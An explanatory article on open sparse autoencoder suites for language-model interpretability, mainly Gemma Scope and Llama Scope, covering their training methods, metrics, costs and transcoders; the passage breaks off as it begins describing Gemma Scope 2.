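# Open releases of sparse autoencoder suites: Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and their successors

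## What is a sparse autoencoder suite, and why release one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an internal vector of a language model as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to see which concepts a model represents as it processes text. Each SAE normally handles one place in one model. A suite is a set of SAEs that a team publishes together to cover many layers, places or sizes of one model or model family. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite for its Gemma 2 models, in July 2024. A group at Fudan University followed in October with Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

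### Activations, layers and sites

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, 42 of them in Gemma 2 9B, and the values the model computes along the way are its activations. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers read. In Gemma 2 9B, this vector has 3,584 entries per token.

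A site is the place in a layer where researchers read the activations. The three usual sites are the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP adds its output. Definitions vary slightly between projects. For the attention output, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention heads' outputs before attention's final linear map, whereas *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the output after that map. The two projects' "attention output" dictionaries therefore describe different vectors.

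### The superposition hypothesis

A neuron, which is a single entry of the activation vector, often has no single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons by proposing that a model represents more features (concepts) than it has dimensions. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes an activation as a sum of independent features, each with its own direction, of which only a few are active at any moment. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks that had to reconstruct many features from a few hidden units. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same toy model,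 the number of features with perpendicular directions can't exceed the number of hidden units, so directions must overlap once there are more features than that. An active feature then produces a faint signal along the directions that overlap with its own, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats this interference as the trade-off for the extra capacity. There is little interference when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time. It is uncertain whether large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and He and colleagues, who adopt the hypothesis, cite counterexamples to it.

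### The equations

If the hypothesis holds, the task is to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. An SAE attempts this with one hidden layer. For an activation x with n entries, an encoder computes M numbers, where M is much larger than n, and a decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each hidden unit, together with its column of the decoder matrix W_dec, is a latent. The column gives a direction in the space of activations, and the unit's entry in f(x) sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. The number of latents, M, is the SAE's width, and their M directions form its dictionary. A latent may or may not capture a feature that the model uses, so Lieberum and colleagues chose a separate word for it. Earlier papers, including some of their own, had used "feature" for both.

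Training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other term counts the nonzero latents, and the constant λ sets the penalty for each. Training does not specify which concepts the SAE should learn, so researchers work out afterwards what a latent might represent by looking at the texts that activate it.

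The function σ determines which latents are active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the plain ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and penalised the sum of the latents' values (an L1 penalty) instead of their number. That penalty is easy to train with, but it pushes every value towards zero, including the values of latents that ought to be active. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did away with it. Their TopK rule keeps the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher picks the level of sparsity directly and trains on the squared error alone. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed the JumpReLU rule for SAEs, in which every latent has its own learned threshold θ:

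JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

With JumpReLU, the number of active latents can vary from token to token, whereas TopK allows the same number for every token, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term.

### A worked example

For example, an SAE for activations with two entries might have three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder is the transpose of the decoder and all biases are zero, each latent's input is the dot product of its direction with the activation. For the activation (3, 4), which is five times (0.6, 0.8), the inputs are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

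| Rule | Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU with encoder biases of −4 | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

With plain ReLU, all three latents fire and the sum contains the same content twice. Lowering the bias turns off the two unwanted latents but also reduces the wanted one from 5 to 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this problem to motivate JumpReLU, which uses a separate threshold to remove the weak signals and leaves the strong one at full value.

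The activation (3, 4) in the example can equally be written as three times (1, 0) plus four times (0, 1). This is a limit of the method, because we cannot tell from the activation alone which description matches the model's own features. The L0 penalty favours the description with one latent because it is shorter.

Thresholds are awkward to train. Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a threshold moves slightly, and for a single activation the usual answer is that it does not change at all: in the example, any common threshold between 4 and 5 gives the same output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many activations does change smoothly. For latent i, with input zᵢ and direction dᵢ, the rate is

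∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | zᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ), where Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂)

Iᵢ is the increase in reconstruction error when a latent right at its threshold is turned off, λ is the resulting decrease in the penalty, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of inputs at the threshold. Training estimates how fast the expected loss changes with θᵢ from the activations in a narrow window around it. It lowers the threshold when Iᵢ is greater than λ and raises it otherwise.

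### Measures of quality

Almost every published SAE comes with three metrics. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Delta LM loss is the rise in the model's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation in the forward pass.

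Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) gives typical values for a small OpenAI model from 2019. His layer 0 SAE used about 12 latents per token and explained 99.15% of the variance (an FVU of 0.0085), and the model's loss rose from 3.3 to 3.32. His layer 10 SAE used about 54 latents per token, with an FVU of about 0.09, and the loss rose to 3.52.

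FVU and delta LM loss can diverge because the model does not depend equally on everything in an activation. Gemma Scope reports similar FVU at all three sites but consistently higher delta LM loss for the residual stream. The paper's explanation is that one MLP or attention output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it has a limited effect, whereas an error in the stream reaches all later layers. Papers also define FVU differently. Llama Scope divides the error by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean, which makes reconstruction look better whenever the mean activation is not zero.

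The choice of baseline matters even more. Some papers report the share of loss that an SAE "recovers" compared with setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by this measure. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model with 10% of its pretraining compute.

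An excellent score doesn't show that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly, yet reveal no structure.

### Why one SAE is affordable and a suite is not

Training an SAE for a small model is cheap. Bloom needed around 20 hours on one graphics card, or perhaps $10 of computing time, to train an SAE with 50,000 latents on GPT-2 Small's activations for a billion tokens. With a better training method, he trained one with 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens in three hours. He held the activations for only about 500,000 tokens in memory at a time, which takes 1.5 gigabytes at 768 four-byte numbers per token.

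For a larger model the vectors are longer, the training runs use more tokens, and there are more layers to cover. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens. For one site of one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the activations take up

8,000,000,000 tokens × 3,584 dimensions × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or about 100 tebibytes (TiB). The model has 42 layers with three sites each, which makes 126 such collections. For all sites and layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B together, Lieberum and colleagues put the total at about 17 pebibytes, each of which is 1,024 TiB.

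A team can avoid storing activations by generating them during training and then discarding them. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller did this for their earliest dictionaries, described in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023), because they had no room for the full set. They kept a buffer of activations from a few thousand passages. But with this method the language model has to run again for every new SAE. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they also wanted to be able to retrain at will with different sparsity settings. They acknowledge that generating activations during training is the better choice for a group that lacks the disk space or knows its settings in advance.

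Besides disk storage, Gemma Scope required more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Wide SAEs are also prone to dead latents, units that stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues report that an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents ended up with 12 million live ones, and that their own runs lost up to 90% of latents until they changed the initialisation and added a corrective term to the loss. A newcomer would need compute for solving these problems as well as for the final run.

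### What was public before August 2024

In an October 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a transformer with a single layer. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Towards monosemanticity*, the SAE broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Marks and Mueller soon published two sets of dictionaries for the MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model from the research group EleutherAI. They had wanted to work on an application but lacked the dictionaries for it. They called the results "decent, but not amazing". In the wider set, between 12% and 23% of the latents were alive, depending on the layer. By March 2024, Marks and colleagues had trained SAEs for all three sites at every layer of Pythia-70M and released them with their code, so a comprehensive suite already existed for a very small model.

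GPT-2 Small attracted the most effort. Bloom's dictionaries of February 2024 covered the residual stream at all 12 layers, with 24,576 latents each according to Neuronpedia, a website where users browse latents and the texts that activate them. That winter, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* added the attention outputs of every layer. Neuronpedia also lists releases from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in May and from OpenAI in June. The OpenAI release is the GPT-2 Small suite that Gao and colleagues published with their TopK paper.

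SAEs for larger models covered fewer layers. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million latents and, according to a comparison by He and colleagues, covered only the middle layer. Both models were proprietary, so outsiders could study the published results but could not run the models and test a latent themselves.

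### The case for a dictionary at every layer

The argument for comprehensive suites comes from circuit analysis, the attempt to trace how a model's parts combine to produce a behaviour. Marks and colleagues had traced circuits in Pythia-70M, which required rewriting the activation at every site as a sum of latents plus an error term, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured the model's preference between "is" and "are". For each latent, they estimated how far this preference would shift if that latent took its value from the other input. They made the latents with large effects the nodes of a graph and used a similar estimate to find the links between them.

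In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", several words back. The resulting graph contained latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, latents that respond to the boundaries of the clause and carry the number forward, and latents that promote the matching verb form. Across the agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a graph of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison somewhat favors the latents, because the error terms also count as nodes and each is a whole vector. A dictionary for the middle layer alone might have revealed that the subject's number was present there, but it could not have shown which earlier latents put it there or which later ones used it.

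A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP in a circuit, so a researcher can trace how individual latents connect the layer's input to its output.

Even with a full set of dictionaries, the trace is incomplete. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms from their circuits, the model's performance collapsed, so some of the computation depended on information that no latent captured. Training the SAEs separately also leaves latents at one layer unmatched to their counterparts at the next. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* addresses this by training a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers.

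Marks and colleagues said that training SAEs was the main bottleneck to moving to larger models, and left the job to others, expecting public dictionaries to appear. In its release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind wrote that earlier work had mostly dealt with tiny models or one layer of a larger one, and that more ambitious research has to decode algorithms that span many layers. According to He and colleagues, a ready-made suite also spares each group from repeating the same training and gives researchers a common language. Lieberum and colleagues called a comprehensive suite "essential" for circuit analysis, and aimed to scale up the Pythia work to models large enough to reason step by step and learn from examples in the prompt.

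## What do Gemma Scope and Llama Scope contain, and how were they trained?

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both include sparse autoencoders for every layer of a modern open-weight model, at all three sites. They differ in how many models and widths they cover, what text they were trained on, and how their teams handled the volume of activations.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B (base); a few layers of 27B (base) and 9B (instruction-tuned) | Llama-3.1-8B (base) |
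| Layers | All 26 of 2B and all 42 of 9B; three each of the other two models | All 32 |
| Sites | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders for 2B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders |
| Widths | 16,384 and 65,536 (2B) or 16,384 and 131,072 (9B) at every site; up to 1,048,576 at a few residual-stream layers | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data (proprietary) | SlimPajama (public) |
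| Tokens per SAE | 4, 8 or 16 billion, depending on width | No total in the paper |
| Activations | Stored on disk, about 20 PiB | Generated during training |
| Activation rule | JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent | TopK in training, JumpReLU with one common threshold afterwards |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | Apache 2.0 |

*Gemma Scope*, by Lieberum and colleagues, covers the two smaller Gemma 2 models completely. For the 27B model, it includes SAEs trained on the residual stream at only three of 46 layers, too few for tracing a circuit. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the project to the entire Gemma 3 family.

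Both suites mainly cover base models, which have been pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions and chat. Gemma Scope also includes SAEs for the instruction-tuned 9B model. Lieberum and colleagues trained these on pretraining documents rather than real conversations, adding the marker for a user's message before each document and the marker for the model's reply after it. Both teams found that their base-model SAEs mostly carry over to the instruction-tuned versions.

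The sites have the same names in both suites but do not match exactly. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs are trained on the vector before attention's final linear map, whereas Llama Scope's are trained on the output of the whole attention layer. Gemma 2 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs are trained on the normalised output.

### Checking the counts

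Lieberum and colleagues describe Gemma Scope as more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total. Readers can check these figures against the paper's list of models, layers, sites and widths.

| Part of the suite | SAEs | Width | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 26 layers × 3 sites | 78 | 16,384 | 1,277,952 |
| 2B, 26 layers × 3 sites | 78 | 65,536 | 5,111,808 |
| 9B, 42 layers × 3 sites | 126 | 16,384 | 2,064,384 |
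| 9B, 42 layers × 3 sites | 126 | 131,072 | 16,515,072 |
| 2B and 9B, three residual-stream layers each | 6 | 1,048,576 | 6,291,456 |
| 2B and 9B, other widths at one middle layer each | 8 | 32,768 to 524,288 | 1,835,008 |
| 27B and instruction-tuned 9B | 9 | 16,384 or 131,072 | 835,584 |
| Total | 431 | | 33,931,264 |

Both claims are correct, although the launch announcement is slightly imprecise about where the latents are. In it, Lieberum and colleagues attribute the 30 million latents to SAEs at every layer and sublayer of the 2B and 9B models. Those 408 SAEs have about 25 million latents in total, and the count passes 30 million only after adding the six SAEs with a million latents each.

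There must be fewer than 34 million different concepts, because every site in the two main models has at least two SAEs of different widths that describe the same activations, and the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next. According to the announcement, many features probably overlap.

Lieberum and colleagues released about five SAEs with different sparsity penalties for each combination of model, site, layer and width, for a total of over 2,000. On the project's download page, they divide the SAEs among nine repositories, where each file path gives the layer, width and average L0. For example, the SAE in the Neuronpedia demo is from layer 20 of the 2B model's residual stream and has 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 71.

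The arithmetic for Llama Scope is simpler:

32 layers × 4 positions × 2 widths = 256

Llama Scope's four positions are the three sites plus a transcoder, so by the usual definition it has 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders. Each of the 128 combinations of layer and position has one dictionary of 32,768 latents and one of 131,072, for a total of 20,971,520 latents. He et al. trained both widths to use 50 latents per token, so researchers have less choice of sparsity than with Gemma Scope.

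### Gemma Scope: training from stored activations

Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 models on text and saved the activations to disk before training any SAEs. They excluded start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. The two smaller models required 17 PiB of storage. Longer training runs for the widest SAEs, activations from the 27B model and a reserve of spare tokens raised the total to about 20 PiB.

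Because activations from the same document resemble each other, Lieberum and colleagues then shuffled them in groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this systematically. They trained the SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion.

Training hundreds of SAEs is much easier if the same settings work for all of them, but the typical length of an activation can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If activations are ten times longer at one site than at another, the squared errors are a hundred times larger, and the same sparsity penalty λ has far less influence. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided the activations at each site by a constant so that their mean squared length was 1. After training, they multiplied the SAE's biases and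 thresholds by the same constant so that users can feed in the model's raw activations.

SAEs are shallow, so the calculations in each training step are quick and the hardware soon needs more data. One step for an SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips and used up 4,096 activations. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take

(8,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096) steps × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds

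or about 24 hours. For Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, each step also has to read

4,096 activations × 3,584 entries × 4 bytes ≈ 59 megabytes

which works out at about 1.3 gigabytes per second. This agrees with the paper's statement that one SAE needs more than 1 GiB/s of disk speed. Lieberum and colleagues were training several SAEs on the same activations with different sparsity penalties, and if each had read the disk separately, the demand would have multiplied.

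To avoid repeated disk reads, Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope using shared data servers. Each server reads one slice of the stored activations for a given layer and site and keeps batches in memory. All the training jobs for that layer and site request batches from the same servers, so one disk read supplies many jobs. The servers keep replacing the oldest batches with new ones. Jobs run at different speeds, and some crash and restart, so each job keeps a record of the batches it has processed, and a server can go through the data again for a job that has fallen behind. The jobs therefore do not all train on exactly the same data in the same order, so two SAEs with different sparsity penalties but otherwise identical settings may also differ slightly in training data. Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth these differences.

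The whole Gemma Scope project used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. According to the launch announcement, this was about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to produce the outputs that the 9B model learned to imitate. Much of the compute was needed because the SAEs are large. An SAE with 131,072 latents on the 9B model's residual stream has two matrices of 131,072 × 3,584 entries each, or about 940 million parameters in total, roughly a tenth of the size of the language model. Gemma Scope has hundreds of billions of parameters across all its SAEs.

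### Llama Scope: training without an archive

He and colleagues did not have the storage for this approach. In their setup, a token takes 2 bytes as text, but its activation in Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes. Like Marks and Mueller, they therefore generated activations during training and kept them in a buffer, which they held in GPU memory. The SAE trains on activations drawn from the buffer in random order. When half of them have been used, the program refills the buffer with new activations from the language model and reshuffles it.

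Generating activations with the language model is slow but needs relatively little memory, whereas training an SAE is fast but takes a lot of memory to hold the SAE and its gradients. He et al. put a full copy of the language model on every GPU, so that all of them generate activations at once, and split the SAE across the GPUs.

Llama Scope reports that one Nvidia A100 is enough to train an SAE on an 8B model without storing activations, and estimates that storing them would require about 2 terabytes and a disk speed of 500 megabytes per second. At 8,192 bytes per token, 2 terabytes holds only about 244 million tokens, so the estimate assumes a much smaller archive than Gemma Scope's, which used about 100 TiB for one site of one layer of the 9B model. Without an archive, the language model had to generate the same activations again to train the second SAE width at each position.

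Llama Scope's training text was a sample of SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and forum answers, in its original proportions, with each document cut to 1,024 tokens. An outside group can obtain this text and attempt a similar training run, whereas Gemma Scope's training text is not public.

### Three changes to TopK

Llama Scope modifies the TopK method of Gao and colleagues by changing the ranking of latents, the activation rule used after training, and the value of K early in training.

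**Decoder norms in the ranking.** The effect of a latent on the reconstruction depends on its value and on the length (the norm) of its decoder direction. Comparing values alone is fair only if all the directions have the same length, so the usual method resets each direction to length 1 after every training step. It also removes the part of each gradient that would only make a direction longer or shorter. He and colleagues suspected that this removal adds noise to the optimiser, which keeps a running average of past gradients. They let the lengths vary and ranked the latents by

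value of latent i × length of its decoder direction

Suppose one latent has a value of 4 and a direction of length 1, while another has a value of 2 and a direction of length 3. The usual ranking, by value, puts the first latent on top, although it adds a vector of length 4 and the second adds one of length 6. The new ranking puts the second on top because it ranks latents by the length of the vector they add. After training, He and colleagues rescaled each direction to length 1 and scaled its latent's encoder weights to compensate, which leaves the reconstruction the same.

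The evidence for this change is weak because He and colleagues suspected bugs in their own implementation of the usual version, which explained at least 0.05 less of the variance in the comparison. They left the matter for later work.

Under TopK, a latent can be inactive on a token simply because 50 others are stronger. After training, Llama Scope replaces this ranking with a single threshold, set so that 50 latents are active per token on average. The resulting JumpReLU rule is applied to each latent separately, but all latents share the same threshold, whereas Gemma Scope learns a threshold for each one.

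He et al. tested the conversion from TopK to JumpReLU on the residual-stream SAEs and got nearly identical sparsity and reconstruction error. Users load the converted version, so Neuronpedia's page for the narrow residual-stream SAE at layer 4 (*4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*) lists the architecture as JumpReLU, although the SAE was trained with TopK throughout.

Llama Scope used K-annealing, which lowers K during training. K began at 4,096, the dimension of the residual stream, and fell to 50 over the first 10% of training. If K is fixed at 50 from the start, a few latents rank highest early in training and the others receive no gradient. In a test at layer 15, almost all latents were active throughout training with annealing, but without it they became active only after about a third of the training steps. Both runs ended with the same reconstruction error, so annealing saved time but did not make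 the SAE more accurate. Llama Scope also reports that dead latents were rarely a problem, and it omits the corrective loss term that Gao and colleagues had used to revive them.

### Sparsity and fidelity

An SAE with more active latents usually reconstructs activations better, so a fair comparison of methods has to hold the number of active latents (L0) fixed. Before the release of Gemma Scope, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK and Gated SAEs, an earlier design by the same group in which a separate gate selects the active latents. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, for all three sites and a range of sparsity levels. At a given L0, JumpReLU increased the model's loss less than Gated SAEs did, and about as much as TopK or slightly less. They called JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over the existing methods. It also has the practical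 advantage that, unlike TopK, it does not have to sort the latents at every step.

For Llama Scope, He and colleagues compared their TopK SAEs with conventional ReLU SAEs. TopK reduced L0 from around 150 to 50 while matching or improving explained variance and delta LM loss. These gains are larger than those of JumpReLU over TopK, but ReLU was an older baseline already known to be weaker. In both suites, wider SAEs reconstruct activations better than narrower ones at the same L0.

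Lieberum and colleagues also measured how reconstruction error varies with a token's position in the text. The error is close to zero for the first few tokens and then rises quickly. For attention outputs, it levels off after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly, while in the residual stream it rises for longer before flattening. They tentatively suggest that attention contributes more as the context grows, while MLPs mostly handle local patterns such as short word sequences. Testing a dictionary on very short prompts may therefore overstate its accuracy.

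Lieberum and colleagues also tested how evenly influence is spread over the active latents. They estimated how strongly each active latent affects the model's score for the correct next token, then used these estimates to calculate an effective number of latents. If four latents are active and equally important, the effective number is 4, but if one of them has nearly all the influence, it is close to 1. They found that influence becomes more evenly spread as L0 increases, most of all in the residual stream. An SAE with high L0 therefore reproduces the activation more faithfully but leaves an investigator with more latents to follow.

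Rounding the SAE weights to a 16-bit format made almost no difference to the results. This is useful for circuit analysis, which requires several SAEs in memory at once. A set of SAEs with 131,072 latents each, one for every layer of the 9B model's residual stream, would take up about 158 gigabytes at 32 bits and about 79 at 16 bits.

### Human and automated ratings

Both groups also tested how understandable the latents are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose 81 JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs from three sites and three layers, with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, without knowing its architecture. They saw texts that activated the latent to different degrees and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it mostly had a single meaning. The 405 answers showed no clear difference between the three architectures.

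With 135 answers per architecture, the 95% margin of error for a proportion near one half is about ±8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small difference. Its results still make it unlikely that JumpReLU gets its better reconstruction by making latents much harder to understand.

An automated test covered far more latents. Google's Gemini Flash received texts with a latent's activation values and wrote an explanation of the latent. In a separate step, it used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would respond to each token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and calculated the correlation between predicted and real values. JumpReLU SAEs had a slightly higher average than Gated SAEs, but the variation within each architecture was much larger than the differences between them. An SAE with random weights scored markedly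 lower but still above zero, so a positive score alone is not evidence that a latent is meaningful. The test also used the same texts for writing and checking each explanation, which makes prediction easier than it would be on new text.

For Llama Scope, He and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 768 latents, 128 from each of six SAEs of 32,768 latents. Three were TopK SAEs, the kind in the suite, and three were ReLU SAEs, with one of each type at layers 7, 15 and 23 of the residual stream. GPT-4o received the 20 texts that activated a latent most strongly and rated the latent from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). Scores did not differ significantly between the TopK and ReLU SAEs.

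He and colleagues then examined some of the latents by hand and judged about 10% of them uninterpretable. The other 90% may not all have clear meanings, because the manual check did not distinguish between scores of 2 and 5, and a score of 2 requires only a broad theme without much structure. The ratings also rest on the strongest activations, where a latent tends to look most consistent, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The raters for Gemma 2 saw weak activations as well and answered a stricter question, so the two studies don't show which suite is easier to interpret.

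### Why the fidelity figures are not comparable

It is tempting to put Llama Scope's explained variance next to Gemma Scope's FVU and see which suite loses less. But the two papers divide the reconstruction error by different quantities. If μ is the mean activation and E stands for an average over tokens, the definitions amount to

Gemma Scope: FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

Llama Scope: 1 − explained variance = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖²

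The denominators are related by

E‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + E‖x − μ‖²

Llama Scope's denominator therefore includes the squared length of the mean, and an SAE can reproduce that mean with its decoder bias alone.

For example, suppose half of the activations are (10, 1) and half are (10, −1). An SAE that always outputs the mean, (10, 0), captures nothing that distinguishes one activation from another. Its squared error is always 1. By Gemma Scope's measure, its FVU is 1, meaning it explains none of the variance, but by Llama Scope's measure it explains 1 − 1/101, or about 99%.

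In general, if the mean accounts for a share m of the average squared length, then

FVU (Gemma Scope's definition) = (1 − explained variance) / (1 − m)

The Llama Scope paper plots explained variance between about 0.64 and 0.76 at layers 7, 15 and 23 of the residual stream. If m were one third, an explained variance of 0.70 would correspond to an FVU of 0.45 rather than 0.30. The paper does not give m, which will differ between layers and sites, but anyone who downloads the model can measure it and convert the figures.

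Both papers define delta LM loss in the same way, so it does not have this problem. Even so, the values come from different models with different tokenizers. Lieberum and colleagues measured it on about 2 million tokens of text like Gemma's pretraining data, and He and colleagues on 50 million tokens of SlimPajama. An increase of 0.1 need not represent the same damage in both settings.

Counts of dead latents are also hard to compare, because the definitions differ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a latent dead if it fires on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. The Llama Scope paper counts a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire at all in 100,000 tokens, and regards a share of about 10% as satisfactory. A latent for a rare topic that comes up once in a million tokens would be alive by the first definition but probably inactive by the second.

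### Is the residual stream the hardest site or the easiest?

The two papers appear to contradict each other about the residual stream. Gemma Scope reports the largest delta LM loss there, while Llama Scope reports that its residual-stream SAEs generally do better than its others on L0, explained variance and delta LM loss. Llama Scope suggests that some features are spread over the outputs of several layers. Each attention or MLP output would then contain only a fragment, which is harder for an SAE to learn than the complete feature in the residual stream.

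However, the plots in the Llama Scope paper show that the written summary is wrong about delta LM loss. For the narrow SAEs, the values range from roughly 0.05 to 2 in the residual stream, 0.02 to 0.2 for MLP outputs, and 0.001 to 0.01 for attention outputs. The residual stream therefore does worst on this metric, as it does in Gemma Scope. The summary's claim may still be right for explained variance, which measures accuracy at the site itself and not the effect on the rest of the model.

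The two metrics can rank SAEs in opposite orders because an attention or MLP output is only one contribution to the residual stream. Suppose the stream has a squared length of 100 and one MLP output has a squared length of 4. If an SAE reconstructs the MLP output with a squared error equal to 30% of that output's squared length, it adds a squared error of 1.2 to the stream. An SAE that reconstructs the stream with a 20% error adds 20. The second SAE reconstructs its own input more accurately but harms the model's predictions far more.

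Delta LM loss is useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same site and layer. Across sites, it mainly reflects how much of the model's information passes through each site, so a low value for an attention SAE is not a sign of an especially good dictionary.

### Transcoders

Lieberum and colleagues also trained one set of transcoders for circuit analysis, on the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents each. The training was almost the same as for the MLP SAEs. An SAE's encoder can start as the transpose of its decoder because both work with the same kind of vector. A transcoder's input and output are different vectors, so they initialized its encoder independently and did not subtract the decoder's bias from the input.

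At the same L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than the MLP SAEs did. This was partly expected, because a transcoder has to predict the MLP's output from its input, which is harder than reconstructing the output from itself, as an SAE does. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had found the opposite on GPT-2 Small in their 2024 paper on transcoders, so Lieberum and colleagues looked for reasons.

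Lieberum and colleagues offered several possible explanations for why their transcoders compared less well with SAEs than those in the earlier study, but did not settle on one. Transcoders may work less well on larger or newer models. Gemma 2, for instance, uses gated MLPs, in which one set of values scales another, while GPT-2 Small does not. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders, or other training details may favour SAEs. The earlier study used a low learning rate and had no method for preventing or reviving dead latents, so its SAEs may have been worse than current ones. Lieberum and colleagues also said there could be a mistake in their own transcoders or in the earlier study's SAEs.

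The higher loss makes transcoders less attractive as a replacement for the MLP, but circuit researchers may accept it to be able to follow individual latents through the layer. Researchers who use Gemma Scope's transcoders this way have to load the language model in a particular way, because Lieberum and colleagues merged the scaling factors of the normalisation step before each MLP into the MLP's weights. Their paper includes the loading code.

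Llama Scope has the more complete set of transcoders, with two widths at all 32 layers, while Gemma Scope has none for its 9B model.

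## What do the later and commercial releases add?

Neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope has SAEs for every layer of a model larger than 9B, both mainly cover base models, and each of their SAEs and transcoders handles one layer at a time. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released on 19 December 2025, addresses all three limitations and changes the training loss. Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2026, covers larger models and a different kind of architecture but reads only the residual stream. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published SAEs for single layers of Meta's Llama models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

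### The contents of Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270M to 27B parameters.

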